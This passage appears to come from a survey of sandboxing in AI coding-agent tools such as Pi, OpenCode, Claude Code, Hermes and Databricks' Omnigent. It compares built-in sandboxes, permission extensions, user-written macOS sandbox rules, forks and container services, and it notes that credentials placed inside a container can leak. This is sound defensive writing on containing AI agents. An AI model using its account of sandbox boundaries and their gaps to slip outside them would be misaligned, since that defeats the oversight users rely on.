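Who makes the tool may matter more than its size. Three of the four model companies supply an operating-system sandbox, and they have paid security staff and corporate customers who ask about isolation. The fourth, Mistral, has a detailed permission system but no sandbox. Eleven tools are too few to separate the effects of money, customers and design preferences.

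Cost has also become a weaker explanation for a missing sandbox since Anthropic released its sandbox component for free. Pi's developers document an extension that uses the component but still leave it out of Pi itself, so for them, at least, the omission is a choice.

### Safeguards from outside the tool

When a tool has no sandbox, somebody else can add one. Pi's extensions can block a command before it runs, and an example extension in the project, about 80 lines long, asks the user before allowing commands such as recursive deletion. According to Pi's introductory document, another extension, Gondolin, keeps Pi and its login for the model provider on the user's machine but runs Pi's built-in tools elsewhere. This protects less than isolating the whole program, because other extensions still run outside the sandbox.

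Other people study a tool from outside to learn what a sandbox has to allow. Agent Safehouse's *Pi Coding Agent* (2026) is one such analysis, based on the version of Pi available in February.

OpenCode's users have done similar work. Roosta (2026), in *sandboxing opencode on macos*, wrote rules for the Mac's built-in sandbox. The rules block all changes to files and all reading in the home directory, then allow only what OpenCode needs. Roosta also turned off several OpenCode background features because each would have needed another exception. The rules restrict reading more than Claude Code's sandbox does by default, but the user has to maintain them, and a new version of OpenCode may need access that they don't allow.

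OpenCode's developers decided not to include a sandbox. The blogger guillaumea runs OpenCode inside an open-source sandbox component that Anthropic built for Claude Code, so the component now protects people who use a rival tool.

One fork of OpenCode, a separate copy of the code maintained by other developers, also adds a sandbox. Its version of OpenCode's *Security* document replaces the passage about having no sandbox with a choice of several, from Bubblewrap to small virtual machines. Users of the fork get a built-in sandbox, but they depend on its maintainers to bring over fixes from the main project.

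Companies that sell or host containers supply much of the rest. OpenCode's policy points users to Docker, and Hermes can run commands on cloud services such as Modal and Daytona. These companies control the container's boundary, but the user decides which folders and passwords to put inside the container. Nous Research warns that code in a container can read and leak any credentials the user passes in.

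In June 2026 Databricks, which sells data and AI software, released Omnigent, an open-source program that runs other agent tools, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi. An organisation can write one set of rules for all of them, and Omnigent enforces it partly through each tool's own hooks. Omnigent also adds a sandbox and a relay that keeps real passwords away from the agent, much as newer versions of Claude Code do on Linux. Databricks didn't find one sandbox that suited every tool. Omnigent puts Claude Code inside its own sandbox but relies on OpenAI's sandbox for Codex.
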